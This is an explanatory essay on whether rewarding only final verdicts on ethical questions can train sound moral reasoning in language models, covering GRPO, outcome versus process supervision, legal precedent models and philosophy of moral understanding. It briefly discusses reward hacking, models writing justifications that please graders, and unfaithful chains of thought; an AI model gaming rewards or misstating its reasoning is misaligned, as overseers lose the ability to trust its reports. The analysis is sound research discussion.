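# Can rewarding only final verdicts on ethical questions train sound moral reasoning?

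## How a model is trained on final verdicts

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one. Developers first fit these probabilities to a very large body of existing writing. Then they adjust them by reinforcement learning, in which the model answers questions, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and an update makes high-reward answers more likely.

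Mathematics suits this second stage because a simple rule can check a final answer. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model whose reward on reasoning tasks depended only on the final answer and, to a lesser extent, on formatting. The researchers gave it no human-written reasoning to copy. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the hope is that the model will learn the steps in between through trial and reward.

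Developers can apply the same method to ethics. They collect questions with two possible answers, such as "wrong" and "not wrong", and label each question with the answer that counts as correct. The labels may come from crowd workers, philosophers or another model. The model writes out some reasoning (its chain of thought) and then a final answer (its verdict). A program rewards the model if the verdict matches the label, and nobody reads the reasoning.

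Such training should make the model's verdicts match the target verdicts more often, but it may not improve the model's reasoning. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue by analogy that a system could perfectly predict how people answer mathematical questions without being good at mathematics, because it would also reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number larger.

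### A missed shift

Dana promised a colleague that she would cover the Saturday shift. On Saturday morning her child had a fever, and Dana stayed home and told no one. Was that wrong?

Suppose the label is "wrong". A model might write this careful chain of thought:

> The child was ill and needed a parent, so Dana had a good reason to miss the shift. But she had no good reason to keep quiet about it, since a message would have taken a minute and given the others time to find someone else. Verdict: wrong.

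Or it might write this careless one:

> Dana agreed to work and then didn't feel like going in. People who let others down for no reason are selfish. Verdict: wrong.

The careless chain is factually wrong, because Dana did have a reason. It also omits her silence, which is the only criticism of her in the careful chain. A program that checks only the verdict cannot distinguish the two answers.

### One training step

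The usual method for this kind of training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). *Structure Over Scale* (2026), for example, still uses it with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

A step begins with the model answering one question several times over. The answers differ because the program draws each token at random. Shao and colleagues drew 64 answers per question and DeepSeek 16; eight will do for Dana. A simple rule finds the verdict in each answer and gives it a 1 or a 0. The program then computes a number called the advantage for each answer:

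advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Say that six of the eight verdicts match the label. The mean is 0.75, the standard deviation is about 0.43, and the group looks like this:

| Reasoning | Verdict | Number of answers | Reward | Advantage of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | wrong | 3 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Careless | wrong | 3 | 1 | +0.58 |
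| Careful, but forgives the silence as a slip on a bad morning | not wrong | 1 | 0 | −1.73 |
| Careless | not wrong | 1 | 0 | −1.73 |

Finally, the update makes tokens in answers with a positive advantage more probable and tokens in answers with a negative advantage less probable, with a push proportional to the advantage. To keep the change small, training caps how much the objective can gain from changing a token's probability in one update and penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy.

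Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so the false statement that Dana "didn't feel like going in" gets +0.58, the same as the remark that a message would have taken a minute. Training pushes down every sentence of the answer that thought about the case and forgave her, three times as hard as it pushes up the careless answers. *VeriGate* (2026), which proposes adding step-by-step checks to GRPO, lists as a limitation of GRPO that it has no explicit way to give different steps different credit. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) defines one indicator for whether the chain of thought is correct and another for whether the answer is correct. It sets the reward equal to the second, so the correctness of the chain of thought does not enter the reward.

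It does not follow that the reasoning is left to chance. Suppose that one style of reasoning ends in the label's verdict with probability s, while the model's answers as a whole do so with probability p. In a large group, the average advantage of that style is roughly

(s − p) / √(p(1 − p))

which is positive whenever the style does better than the model's average. So the update can favor careful reasoning without anyone reading it, provided that careful reasoning matches the label more often. In Dana's group it does not. Careful and careless answers each match three times out of four, and the pushes on each style sum to nothing (3 × 0.58 − 1.73 ≈ 0). Much of the disagreement over verdict-only reward comes down to how often real moral questions look like Dana's group, bearing in mind that on a two-way question even a coin flip matches half the time.

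Under this formula, if all eight verdicts match, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question, even if half of the chains contain falsehoods. If seven match, the one that doesn't gets an advantage of −2.65, compared with −1 in an evenly split group. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, dropped the division by the standard deviation when they trained a model to argue moral dilemmas, saying that it biases updates toward questions where the rewards vary little.

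In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) used GRPO on real two-option dilemmas, with four answers per question. A rule identified the action the model chose in each answer. The answer earned 3 points if the target moral theory favored that action, lost 1 if it did not, and lost 3 if the rule could find no clear decision. When a group contains only +3s and −1s, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages as scores of 1 and 0 would. An and Du also added 0.3 points for each word on a list associated with the theory, up to a maximum of 2, so their reward was not strictly verdict-only, though counting words does not assess the reasons given.

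### Feedback on the answer and feedback on the steps

Rewarding only final verdicts on ethical questions is a form of outcome supervision, which is feedback on the final answer alone. Feedback on the steps or reasons that lead to the answer is called process supervision.

This distinction is separate from whether a model shows its reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on grade-school problems. The models wrote out steps under both, and only the feedback differed. In the formal version in *The Critical Horizon* (2026), a learner under outcome supervision has the full record of what happened at each step, but no mark for whether any step was correct.

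GRPO can work with either. In Shao and colleagues' process version, a second model scores each step, the program normalizes the scores across the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later ones. A low score for the careless chain's first sentence would then count against the tokens in that sentence, whatever the verdict. For moral questions, the feedback is often based on a rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring reasoning. In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the GRPO formula but used a rubric score in place of the match. They calculated this score as the weighted share of good criteria that an answer met, minus the weighted share of bad ones.

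Process supervision costs more than grading only final answers. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) could check final answers to competition mathematics problems automatically, but had to pay people to mark individual steps as positive, negative or neutral. They also point out that grading only the final answer counts a solution as correct even if it reached that answer by incorrect reasoning.

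### What would count as sound

Moral reasoning is sound if it gets the facts right, identifies and weighs what matters, supports the verdict, actually produces it, and stays reliable when the case changes. A chain of thought can pass some of these tests and fail others, so each needs its own check.

Facts are the easiest part of a chain to check, because a reader can compare each statement with the case. Uesato and colleagues had annotators mark the first step containing a major mistake, meaning either false information or a move that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Only the first half of that definition applies easily to ethics, since the second half assumes there is a correct solution. The careless chain fails this check at its first sentence. The careful chain adds a claim that is not in the case, that a message takes a minute, but no reasonable checker would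 object to it.

Researchers can check whether a chain finds what matters by scoring it against a rubric. For *MoReBench* (2025), a set of 1,000 moral cases, experts wrote at least 20 criteria per case and weighted each by importance. Kilov and colleagues tested this more directly by having models list the morally relevant features of a case and divide 100 points among them. In a second experiment, they buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, because most test cases, like Dana's, come with the important facts already picked out. A low score can also result from a flawed rubric. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) found that 44% of the human-written rubrics they examined from *MoReBench* broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria should be general.

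A second reader can check whether the reasons support the verdict from the text alone, by reading it with the verdict removed and judging which verdict follows. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) automated a version of this test in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They deleted the answer from the chain and had another model answer twice, once with the question and the chain and once with only the chain. If the two answers agreed, they counted the chain as sufficient by itself. They call this a permissive measure, and it is even more permissive with two options, where blind guesses agree half the time. The careless chain would pass, because "wrong" would follow if Dana really had let people down for no reason. But *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 models and found that some gave justifications that did not fit the action they chose.

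A chain can support a verdict without having produced it. Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasoning produced the answer. Even the careful chain might be unfaithful, if the model's answer was fixed at "wrong" as soon as it processed the words "told no one" and the rest of the chain had no effect. Yu and colleagues test for this by cutting the chain short after each token in turn and forcing the model to answer at once. They measure how much the probability of the final answer differs from its value with the full chain, and average the differences over all the cuts. A result near zero means that the answer was fixed before the reasoning began. A high result is weaker evidence of faithfulness, since dependence on the text is only one aspect of it. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) checks whether the chain takes a side in the first third of its analysis,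 before it addresses the other party's position. This check is cruder but needs no access to probabilities.

The last test uses new cases. Suppose Dana had phoned her manager at six that morning. The careful chain's objection would no longer apply, so its verdict should change to "not wrong", whereas reasoning that simply calls people selfish for letting others down would probably still lead to "wrong". Other changes, such as moving the shift to Sunday, should make no difference. Zhu and Lazar cite work in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%. The test needs both kinds of change, because a model that answers "wrong" to everything would pass if only irrelevant details changed. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues saw something similar. After training, their model's verdicts flipped about half as often when they swapped the order of the options, but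 the model became worse at identifying the moral of a fable.

None of the five tests assumes a particular ethical theory. A utilitarian could condemn Dana's silence for the trouble it caused, and someone who takes promises very seriously could condemn it because only the colleague could release her from her word. Both chains could pass. The phone call might satisfy the utilitarian but not the promise-keeper, so the last test has to check whether the verdict changes as the chain's own reasons imply, not as the examiner would like. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, is similarly neutral in defining ethics as concerned with what one ought to do, where failing to do it could justify guilt or blame. Neutrality is hardest to maintain in the test of what matters, because whoever writes the rubric has to decide what goes in it.

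Researchers disagree about how rewarding only verdicts affects moral reasoning. Some think it is enough, because over many varied questions sound reasoning will match the labels more often than unsound reasoning, so training will select for it. Others think the reasons must be rewarded too, because a model can also match labels through shortcuts, which are features that predict the label without being reasons for the verdict. Snoswell and colleagues hold a third view, that reasonable people disagree about many ethical questions, so there is often no single correct verdict to reward.

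## The case that rewarding verdicts is enough

The main argument for this view is that training will select for sound reasoning, because such reasoning matches the labels more often.

A single question may not be enough for this. In Dana's group, careful and careless answers matched the label equally often. But suppose the training set has four versions of her story. Either her child is ill or she would rather go to the beach, and either she phones her manager at six or she tells no one. The label is "not wrong" only when the child is ill and she phones. A model that answers "wrong" whenever someone misses a promised shift will match three of the four labels. So will a model that answers "wrong" only when Dana tells no one, because it will answer "not wrong" when she phones but goes to the beach. A model that considers both her reason and whether she phones can match all four. With more versions,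 such as one in which the colleague releases her from the promise, crude rules should match a smaller share of the labels.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* proves a version of this argument for GRPO. If a correct chain of thought is more likely than an incorrect one to end in the correct answer, and the model gives many answers to each question, each update makes correct chains more common on average. The paper tests this only on mathematics, but nothing in the proof is specific to mathematics, so it would also apply to ethics if correct chains were more likely to end in correct answers there.

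*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) shows that, on a toy problem, a very small model can learn to reason step by step when only its final answer is rewarded. The model receives a jumbled list of links that make up two separate chains of points, along with a starting point on one of them, and must name the last point on that chain. It can write down other points first, but its reward depends only on where it stops. The paper proves that training leads the model to follow the chain one link at a time, even though wandering back and forth until it hit the end could also earn almost full reward.

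This question also has only two possible answers, so a blind guess would be right half the time. Having two options therefore does not by itself prevent rewards for final answers from selecting for reasoning. But Ran-Milo and colleagues also showed that, under standard assumptions, no model of fixed depth can reliably solve their problem in a single step, whereas a model can give a verdict on Dana in a single step and may often be right.

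### Verdicts are easier to grade than reasons

Graders may also recognize a right verdict more reliably than they can grade the reasons for it. Most people would probably agree that Dana should have told someone, but they would agree less on whether the careful chain gave enough weight to her promise. A utilitarian and someone who puts more weight on promises might reach the same verdict and still mark down each other's reasons. On similar grounds, Lord Mansfield, an eighteenth-century English judge, is said to have advised a colonial governor to give his decisions without reasons.

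AI developers have made this argument about mathematics and code. According to *Expanding RL with Verifiable Rewards Across Diverse Domains* (2025), researchers usually count a mathematical solution as correct if its final answer is correct, because nobody has a reliable way to assess the individual steps. The DeepSeek team tried process reward models, which are models that score individual steps, and in *DeepSeek-R1* it gave three reasons for doing without them:

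- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to determine whether a step is correct. Models may not mark steps well enough, and marking by hand does not scale.
- Using a model to score steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", which means earning reward in a way that defeats its purpose. Retraining the scoring model takes more computing power and complicates the process.

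The team still found process reward models useful for choosing among finished answers and guiding search, but said that in large-scale reinforcement learning they did not add enough to justify the extra computation.

The worry about hacking also applies to models that score final answers, so DeepSeek avoided those for reasoning tasks too. It used fixed rules instead, such as comparing a number with the known answer or running a program on test cases. Comparing a verdict on Dana with a label is just as mechanical, so an eloquent chain of thought can't change the result. But if the label is wrong, the rule will reward the wrong verdict.

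In *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI also reported strong performance from a deliberately simple method that used no process reward models. The reward was 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 if it was not.

Neither team was writing about ethics. DeepSeek used its rules for mathematics, code and logic, and warned that dependable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing. Kimi's questions came from science, coding and general reasoning, and the team removed true-or-false questions because they are too easy to guess. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025), by contrast, turns open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions so that this kind of reward can apply to them.

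DeepSeek graded some of the reasoning when it trained its model for general use. One reward model scored how helpful a response was from the final summary alone, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. Another scored whether the response was harmful, based on both the reasoning and the summary. Training against harmful responses is the part of DeepSeek's training closest to ethics, so the use of reasoning grades there counts somewhat against extending the team's argument to ethics.

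### Room to find better reasons

If nobody grades the reasoning, the model is free to find better reasons than its graders have. DeepSeek withheld human-written solutions from its model because it hypothesized that "human-defined reasoning patterns may limit model exploration". The team pointed out that people often leave out the steps where they reflect on or check a solution, and that a model trained to imitate people is limited by their examples. During training, the model began to check its work and try alternatives without being shown how, and its mathematics scores rose.

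A common reinforcement learning method estimates how likely the model is to succeed from each point in its reasoning, then penalizes steps that lower the estimate. The Kimi team suspected that this would work poorly for long chains of thought, because a model that makes a mistake and recovers from it learns how to recover. A chain of thought about Dana might open with her fever as an excuse, then turn to why she sent no message. Someone grading each sentence might penalize the opening, although taking the excuse seriously arguably improved the reasoning.

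Rewarding only verdicts also gives a model no incentive to write reasoning that pleases graders. If graders reward reasons, a model can learn to add whatever they like to read, such as a sympathetic remark about the child, without using it to reach the verdict.

The model has this freedom only in its reasons, not in its verdict. If better reasoning leads it to a verdict that the labelers did not reach, training will make that reasoning less likely, as it did with the answer in which the model thought about the case and forgave Dana.

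### Learning from the total alone

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under a standard assumption about coverage, outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. This is evidence against the objection that a single mark at the end carries too little information to learn from.

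In their main result, a learner has n records of multi-step attempts. Each step earns a reward, but the learner sees only the total for each attempt. It finds the step rewards that best fit the totals, then uses them as if someone had marked every step. This is like working out the price of each item in a shop from receipts that show only totals, which is possible if the baskets vary enough. For any policy (a way of choosing steps), the error in its estimated average total is, up to a constant, at most

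H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails, and C measures coverage. Each combination of a situation and a step has one probability under the policy and another in the records, and C is the largest ratio of the first to the second. The theorem is useful only if C is not too large, because nobody can infer the reward for a combination that never appears in the records.

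Suppose judging Dana's case takes three steps: noticing the fever, noticing the silence and weighing one against the other. The model that produced the records took the good option at each step one time in ten, independently of the other steps. A policy that always takes the good option is ten times as likely to take it at any given step, so C is 10. Only one record in a thousand contains all three good steps, so comparing whole records would give a coefficient of 1,000. With ten steps, that coefficient would be 10 billion. Jia and colleagues proved that the smaller coefficient, C, is enough.

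The smaller number applies only if different routes can lead to the same situation. In a chain of thought, the situation is all the text so far, which includes every earlier step. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when a model adds each token to its context, covering the steps essentially means covering whole records, so C in the example goes back up to 1,000.

A set of ethical questions could still meet the assumption if the model already wrote complete, sound chains of reasoning fairly often and the questions were varied. If Dana phones only in the versions where her child is ill, the model cannot learn from the labels whether a phone call would excuse a trip to the beach. Moral considerations also affect one another (a promise made under threat may count for little, for example), so the set has to cover combinations of them. The number of possible combinations doubles with every new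 yes-or-no consideration. A large set of everyday dilemmas would probably cover the common combinations but miss many of the rare ones.

A bigger problem with applying the theorem to moral reasoning is that it assumes the total reward is the sum of the step rewards, so a bad step should lower the total. When only the verdict is rewarded, the careless chain about Dana gets full marks despite its false first sentence. The theorem can still apply if all the reward is assigned to the last step, where the model gives its verdict, but then the "process" rewards would not penalize the falsehood either. Jia and colleagues proved that a learner loses little by seeing only the total, but they did not show that the total measures sound reasoning.

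The same problem affects another of their results, that developers can derive valid step rewards from outcomes by measuring how much each step raises the expected final reward. The false claim that Dana "didn't feel like going in" would probably score well on this measure, because it makes the verdict "wrong" more likely.

The main theorem also concerns a fixed set of records, whereas GRPO has the model produce new answers as it learns. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied that kind of learning in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* and found an efficient method that uses only outcomes, again under a coverage condition. But they also constructed a two-step problem in which a learner given only the total reward needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the complexity of the reward function. If the learner is given the reward for each step, the number grows only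 with the square of that complexity.

### What the argument needs in ethics

No one seems to have published a defense of verdict-only reward for ethics in particular. The closest work is by Zhang and colleagues, who found that methods designed to keep a model's answers diverse had no clear advantage on moral reasoning over methods that simply maximize reward. They also found that high-scoring answers were more alike in moral reasoning than in mathematics, and they offer this as the explanation. Their result suggests that the usual training methods can work on moral questions. But their reward was a rubric score, so the result does not show whether a verdict could replace it, and the rubrics may have made the high-scoring answers alike.

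The case for ethics therefore rests on extending the arguments from mathematics and code, and the extension needs three conditions.

Sound reasoning must beat every shortcut on the training questions, not just the average one. Suppose sound reasoning matches 90% of the labels, one shortcut matches 95%, and everything else matches 50%. Sound reasoning will probably become more common at first, as it replaces the reasoning that matches 50%. Once little of that is left, the shortcut starts to replace sound reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* concedes that a model's existing biases can happen to produce right answers, and that training may then reinforce those biases.

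The labels must also be right, or at least not wrong in a consistent direction. If someone flipped one label in ten at random, perfect reasoning would match only 90% of the labels, but it would still score highest, because the flips would move every other approach's score toward 50% too. Consistent errors are more dangerous. If the labelers judge mothers who miss work more harshly than fathers who do, a model with the same prejudice could match more labels than a model that reasons well.

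Finally, the model must already produce sound reasoning some of the time. DeepSeek's early attempts with smaller models did not meaningfully improve performance on competition mathematics. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that training on their toy problem works if enough of the questions need only a few steps, and that without such questions the model barely changes even after an exponentially long time. Developers could include easy moral cases for the same reason. But they might not notice if the model lacked the ability to begin with, because a model that cannot reason about promises will still match about half of the labels on two-way questions, whereas one that cannot do competition mathematics gets almost everything wrong. Training will then strengthen whatever moral reasoning happened to come before those matches.

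## The case that the reasons must be rewarded too

The main argument for rewarding reasons as well as verdicts is that any finite set of verdicts fits many different sets of reasons. A model cannot learn from the verdicts alone which set to use, and different sets may lead to different verdicts on new cases.

Suppose a model trains on three broken promises:

| Case | Label |
| --- | --- |
| Ana promised to drive her neighbor to the hospital but went to a film, and the neighbor missed an appointment. | wrong |
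| Ben promised to help a friend move. The friend hired movers and told him not to come, so he stayed home. | not wrong |
| Carla promised to return a ladder by Friday but kept it, and the owner had to rent another. | wrong |

One rule that fits all three labels is that breaking a promise is wrong if it leaves someone worse off. Another is that breaking a promise is wrong unless the other person has agreed to let it go. Suppose Dev promised his dying aunt he would tend her roses, then let them wither after she died. If the dead cannot be harmed, nobody is worse off, so the harm rule gives "not wrong". But his aunt never released him, so the release rule gives "wrong". A model that matched all three labels could answer either way.

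A developer could label Dev's case too, which would eliminate one of these rules, but others would remain. If cases can differ in n yes-or-no respects, there are 2^n kinds of case and 2^(2^n) ways of assigning verdicts to them. After k of those kinds are labeled, 2^(2^n − k) ways remain possible. If n is 10, there are 1,024 kinds of case, and a developer who labeled 1,000 of them would still leave about 17 million possible rules. Labeling the last 24 would determine every verdict but not the reasons, because two people can condemn Ana for different reasons.

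This count treats all rules as equally likely, but training favors some over others. Most of the 17 million are arbitrary patchworks that no model would learn. Ran-Milo and colleagues' model, for example, learned the efficient method rather than a wasteful one that earned almost as much reward. So the argument shows that if training does find the right rule among those that fit the labels, something besides the labels must explain why. It doesn't prove that verdict-only reward produces bad reasons. A preference for simple rules won't always be enough to select the right one, since the harm rule and the release rule are about equally simple.

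### What a stated reason adds to a precedent

Judges have a similar problem, because past decisions are in effect labeled cases. On one popular account of the common law, a court must either follow a binding precedent or distinguish it by pointing to a relevant difference. Legal theorists have two formal models of how much this requires, and both describe a case as a set of factors, each favoring one side.

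Under the result model, only a past case's facts and outcome bind later decisions. A past decision for one side controls a new case only if the new case is at least as strong for that side. The new case must contain every factor that favored the winner in the past case, and no new factor that favors the loser.

Under the reason model, which John Horty developed from work by Grant Lamond, the court's stated reason matters too. In deciding the case, the court ranks that reason above every opposing reason present in it, and later courts must not contradict the ranking.

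*Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) gives the example of an airline that refused to carry a passenger's pet crocodile. The animal was restrained, which favored the passenger, but the court found no discrimination because the crocodile was a safety or hygiene risk. The next passenger has a dog that is also restrained and a risk, but it is an assistance animal. Under the result model, this extra factor frees the court to find for the passenger on any ground. Under the reason model, the court may still find for the passenger, but its reason must include the dog being an assistance animal. The court cannot rely on the restraint alone, because the precedent ranked the risk above it.

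Both models allow the same outcomes for the dog. They allow different outcomes when a court mentions only some of the factors on the winner's side. Suppose the crocodile was also large and noisy, but the court cited only the risk. Then consider later passengers with caged pets that are not assistance animals:

| Pet | Result model | Reason model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risky, large and noisy | Airline must win | Airline must win |
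| Risky and large, but quiet | Open | Airline must win |
| Risky and noisy, but small | Open | Airline must win |
| Risky, but small and quiet | Open | Airline must win |
| Large and noisy, but no risk | Open | Open |

If k factors favored the winner and the court cited r of them, the reason model settles 2^(k − r) times as many combinations of those factors as the result model does. If the court cites all of them, the two models settle the same number. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) accordingly treats the result model as a special case of the reason model.

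A bare label is like a precedent under the result model, but worse. The result model assumes that everyone already knows which side each factor favors, while an AI model trained on labels has to work that out too.

A sentence of explanation would not settle everything either. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) points out that 26 factors can produce 2^26 (about 67 million) different case descriptions, so under the result model a court can easily find some difference that lets it avoid following a precedent. The reason model reduces this problem but leaves much of it unsolved. Splitting each case into issues, as the paper does, helps much more. No issue in the paper's scheme has more than five components, so at most 32 precedents settle any one of them, and fewer than 150 settle them all. This suggests that developers might gain more from labeling separate questions, such as whether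 Dana had a good excuse and whether she could have sent a message, than from adding a short reason to each verdict.

Mullins notes that later courts sometimes narrow a precedent by making it depend on facts the first court never relied on. One might decide, for example, that the crocodile lost because it was risky and large. If courts can do this without limit, the reason model collapses into the result model, and stated reasons no longer constrain later decisions. Mullins defends the reason model by treating such narrowing as a restricted way of overruling a precedent. Horty had already found another collapse when he let factors come in degrees, and he proposed a repair in *Modifying the reason model* (2020). Moral considerations often come in degrees, such as how ill Dana's child is or how early she phones.

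The same thing could go wrong in training. If a model treats "because she told no one" as a remark about only Dana's case, it learns no more than it would from the verdict "wrong" alone.

### Feedback that carries a reason

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built an agent that learns from reasons, using a logic also based on Horty's work. The agent, which is not a language model, moves around a small simulated grid and has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. If it collides with someone on the bridge, it may push them into the river. People also sometimes fall in on their own and drown unless the agent pulls them out.

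The agent starts with no moral reasons. When it neglects an obligation, a component called the moral judge returns two things: the obligation that the agent missed and the fact that gave rise to it. If the agent carries on with its delivery while someone is drowning, it receives "rescue" and "there is a person in the water". It then makes two changes:

- It adds the rule that a person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue, unless it already has that rule.
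- It ranks this rule above every rule that it was acting on when it made the mistake.

From then on, the agent applies the new ranking whenever the same morally relevant facts hold. From a one-point penalty, it would have learned only that something was wrong with its last move, and it would have needed more episodes to work out whether the problem was the person, the bridge or the route.

Dargasz used ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agent how to make deliveries and rescue people, then gave it 100 episodes of feedback from the judge. The agent learned both intended reasons and, as this judge wanted, learned to put rescuing people above not pushing them. In 1,000 test episodes it delivered every package. Someone ended up in the water in 631 of them, and the agent rescued them every time. It pushed someone off the bridge in 44 episodes, exactly those in which its two obligations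 conflicted. Many people would object to that ranking, but they could at least find it by reading the agent's rules.

The task was much easier than moral reasoning in a language model. The simulation gave the agent a list of the morally relevant facts, the agent had to learn only two reasons, and the judge was a program with fixed rules. The agent was also built to act on its rules, whereas a language model's chain of thought may not reflect how it reached its answer.

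Even so, learning the right reasons did not fully determine the agent's behavior. The judge expected it to stay off the bridge while someone else was on it, but the agent had learned only to avoid pushing people. The judge also wanted it to rescue whoever fell in first, but it went to whoever was nearest. The mismatch came from the separate rewards that had taught it how to act.

A similar method for language models would give feedback such as "wrong, because she told no one" and reward reasoning chains that rely on that reason. A person or another model would then have to judge whether a chain really relies on it, and the model being trained might learn to write more polished justifications instead of reasoning better.

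### When a majority verdict has no majority reason

Feedback that carries a reason also raises the question of whose reason it should be. Developers often take the majority answer of several labelers as the label, and a majority can agree on a verdict without agreeing on any reason for it. Legal scholars call the court version of this problem the doctrinal paradox. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, illustrate it with three judges in a contract case, where the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it:

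| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge Y | No | Yes | No |
| Judge Z | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the judges vote on each issue, the defendant loses. If they vote on the case as a whole, the defendant wins.

Three labelers could split in the same way over Dana. Suppose they all agree that her silence was wrong only if she owed her colleagues a message and could reasonably have sent one. The first thinks both are true. The second thinks she owed a message but couldn't reasonably have sent it while looking after a sick child. The third thinks she could reasonably have sent one but didn't owe it, because covering the shift was a favor. The majority label is therefore "not wrong".

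A chain of thought that concludes she acted wrongly because she owed a message and could have sent it matches the majority view on both points, yet gets no reward. A chain can get the reward by following either dissenting labeler's reasoning, but each depends on a claim that two of the three labelers reject. If labelers were independent and equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of views, this split among labelers would occur on 6 questions in 64, or about 9%.

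Changing the voting method doesn't remove the problem. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, restates a theorem that he and Philip Pettit had proved. It shows that no method can do all of the following:

- accept any combination of views, as long as each person's own views are complete and consistent
- give everyone's views equal weight
- decide each proposition only from people's views on that proposition, using the same rule for all of them
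- always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments.

A group can avoid contradicting itself by voting only on the premises and deriving the conclusion, or by voting only on the conclusion, as verdict labels do. List also proved that majority voting stays consistent if the voters can be arranged in a line so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. Labelers who differed only in strictness could be arranged this way, but Dana's three labelers can't.

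The paradox does not prove that reasons should take priority when they conflict with verdicts. Kornhauser and Sager argue that when three friends are choosing a restaurant, nobody needs to examine the reasons for their votes, because each friend has the final say over his or her own preferences. Judgments are different because they can be right or wrong by an outside standard. If labelers are making a judgment when they call Dana's silence wrong, it matters whether they have good reasons.

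Even then, theorists disagree about what a group should do. Kornhauser and Sager contrast Pettit, who gives priority to the group's reasons, with Ronald Dworkin, whose ideal judge looks for the best principle that fits the outcomes of past cases, whatever reasons the courts gave. Supporters of verdict-only reward hope for something fairly close to Dworkin's judge. But the reward is the same for any principle that fits, whereas the judge is supposed to look for the best one.

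Developers who want to reward reasons would also have to make a choice, because training a model toward the majority's view on every point, including the verdict, would sometimes reward a contradiction.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some philosophers argue that a person can reach the right verdict and still lack something morally important. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) calls what is missing moral understanding and defines it as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why Dana's silence was wrong can follow an explanation of why it was wrong, explain it in their own words, infer the verdict from the reasons, and give the reasons when told the verdict. They can also draw both kinds of inference in similar cases. Someone who only heard from a trustworthy friend that the silence was wrong may know that it was, but lack these abilities. Hills thinks people usually need practice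 to acquire them. Rewarding only verdicts gives a model feedback on its verdicts but none on its explanations.

Hills gives two reasons why understanding matters. First, it helps people make true judgments in other circumstances. The model needed that ability in Dev's case. Second, on her account, an action has moral worth only if the person does the right thing for the right reasons.

Paulina Sliwa rejects Hills's definition. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, she argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. If Sliwa is right, the ability to explain a verdict may matter less than Hills thinks. But matching a fixed set of labels would still not be enough, because the ability to know right from wrong has to extend to new cases.

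In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly also holds that people deserve praise for a right action only if they do it for the reasons that make it right. She discusses Kant's example of a grocer who charges fair prices because honesty is good for business. She argues that even if the profit motive reliably led to right actions, it would still be an accident that the grocer acted well, so reliability is not enough for moral worth.

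Another of her examples is Ron, an extremist who believes that killing is wrong only when the victim is Jewish. He wants to kill Tamara but refrains because she is Jewish. Ron does the right thing because he thinks it is right, but his reason for thinking so is morally irrelevant. Even a developer who doesn't care whether a model deserves praise should worry about Ron's rule, because it would match every label in a training set where all the victims happened to be Jewish, yet permit the murder of anyone else.

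Arpaly's discussion of Huckleberry Finn gives less support to grading reasons. Huck has absorbed the view that helping Jim escape from slavery is stealing, and he concludes that he should turn Jim in, but finds that he can't. On Arpaly's reading, he has come to see Jim as a person without realizing it, so he acts for the right reason even though all his explicit reasoning points the other way. A grader who read only Huck's deliberation would mark him down, while one who looked only at his action would reward him. Rewarding stated reasons therefore helps only to the extent that they are the reasons acted on.

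### Does an adviser need more than reliability?

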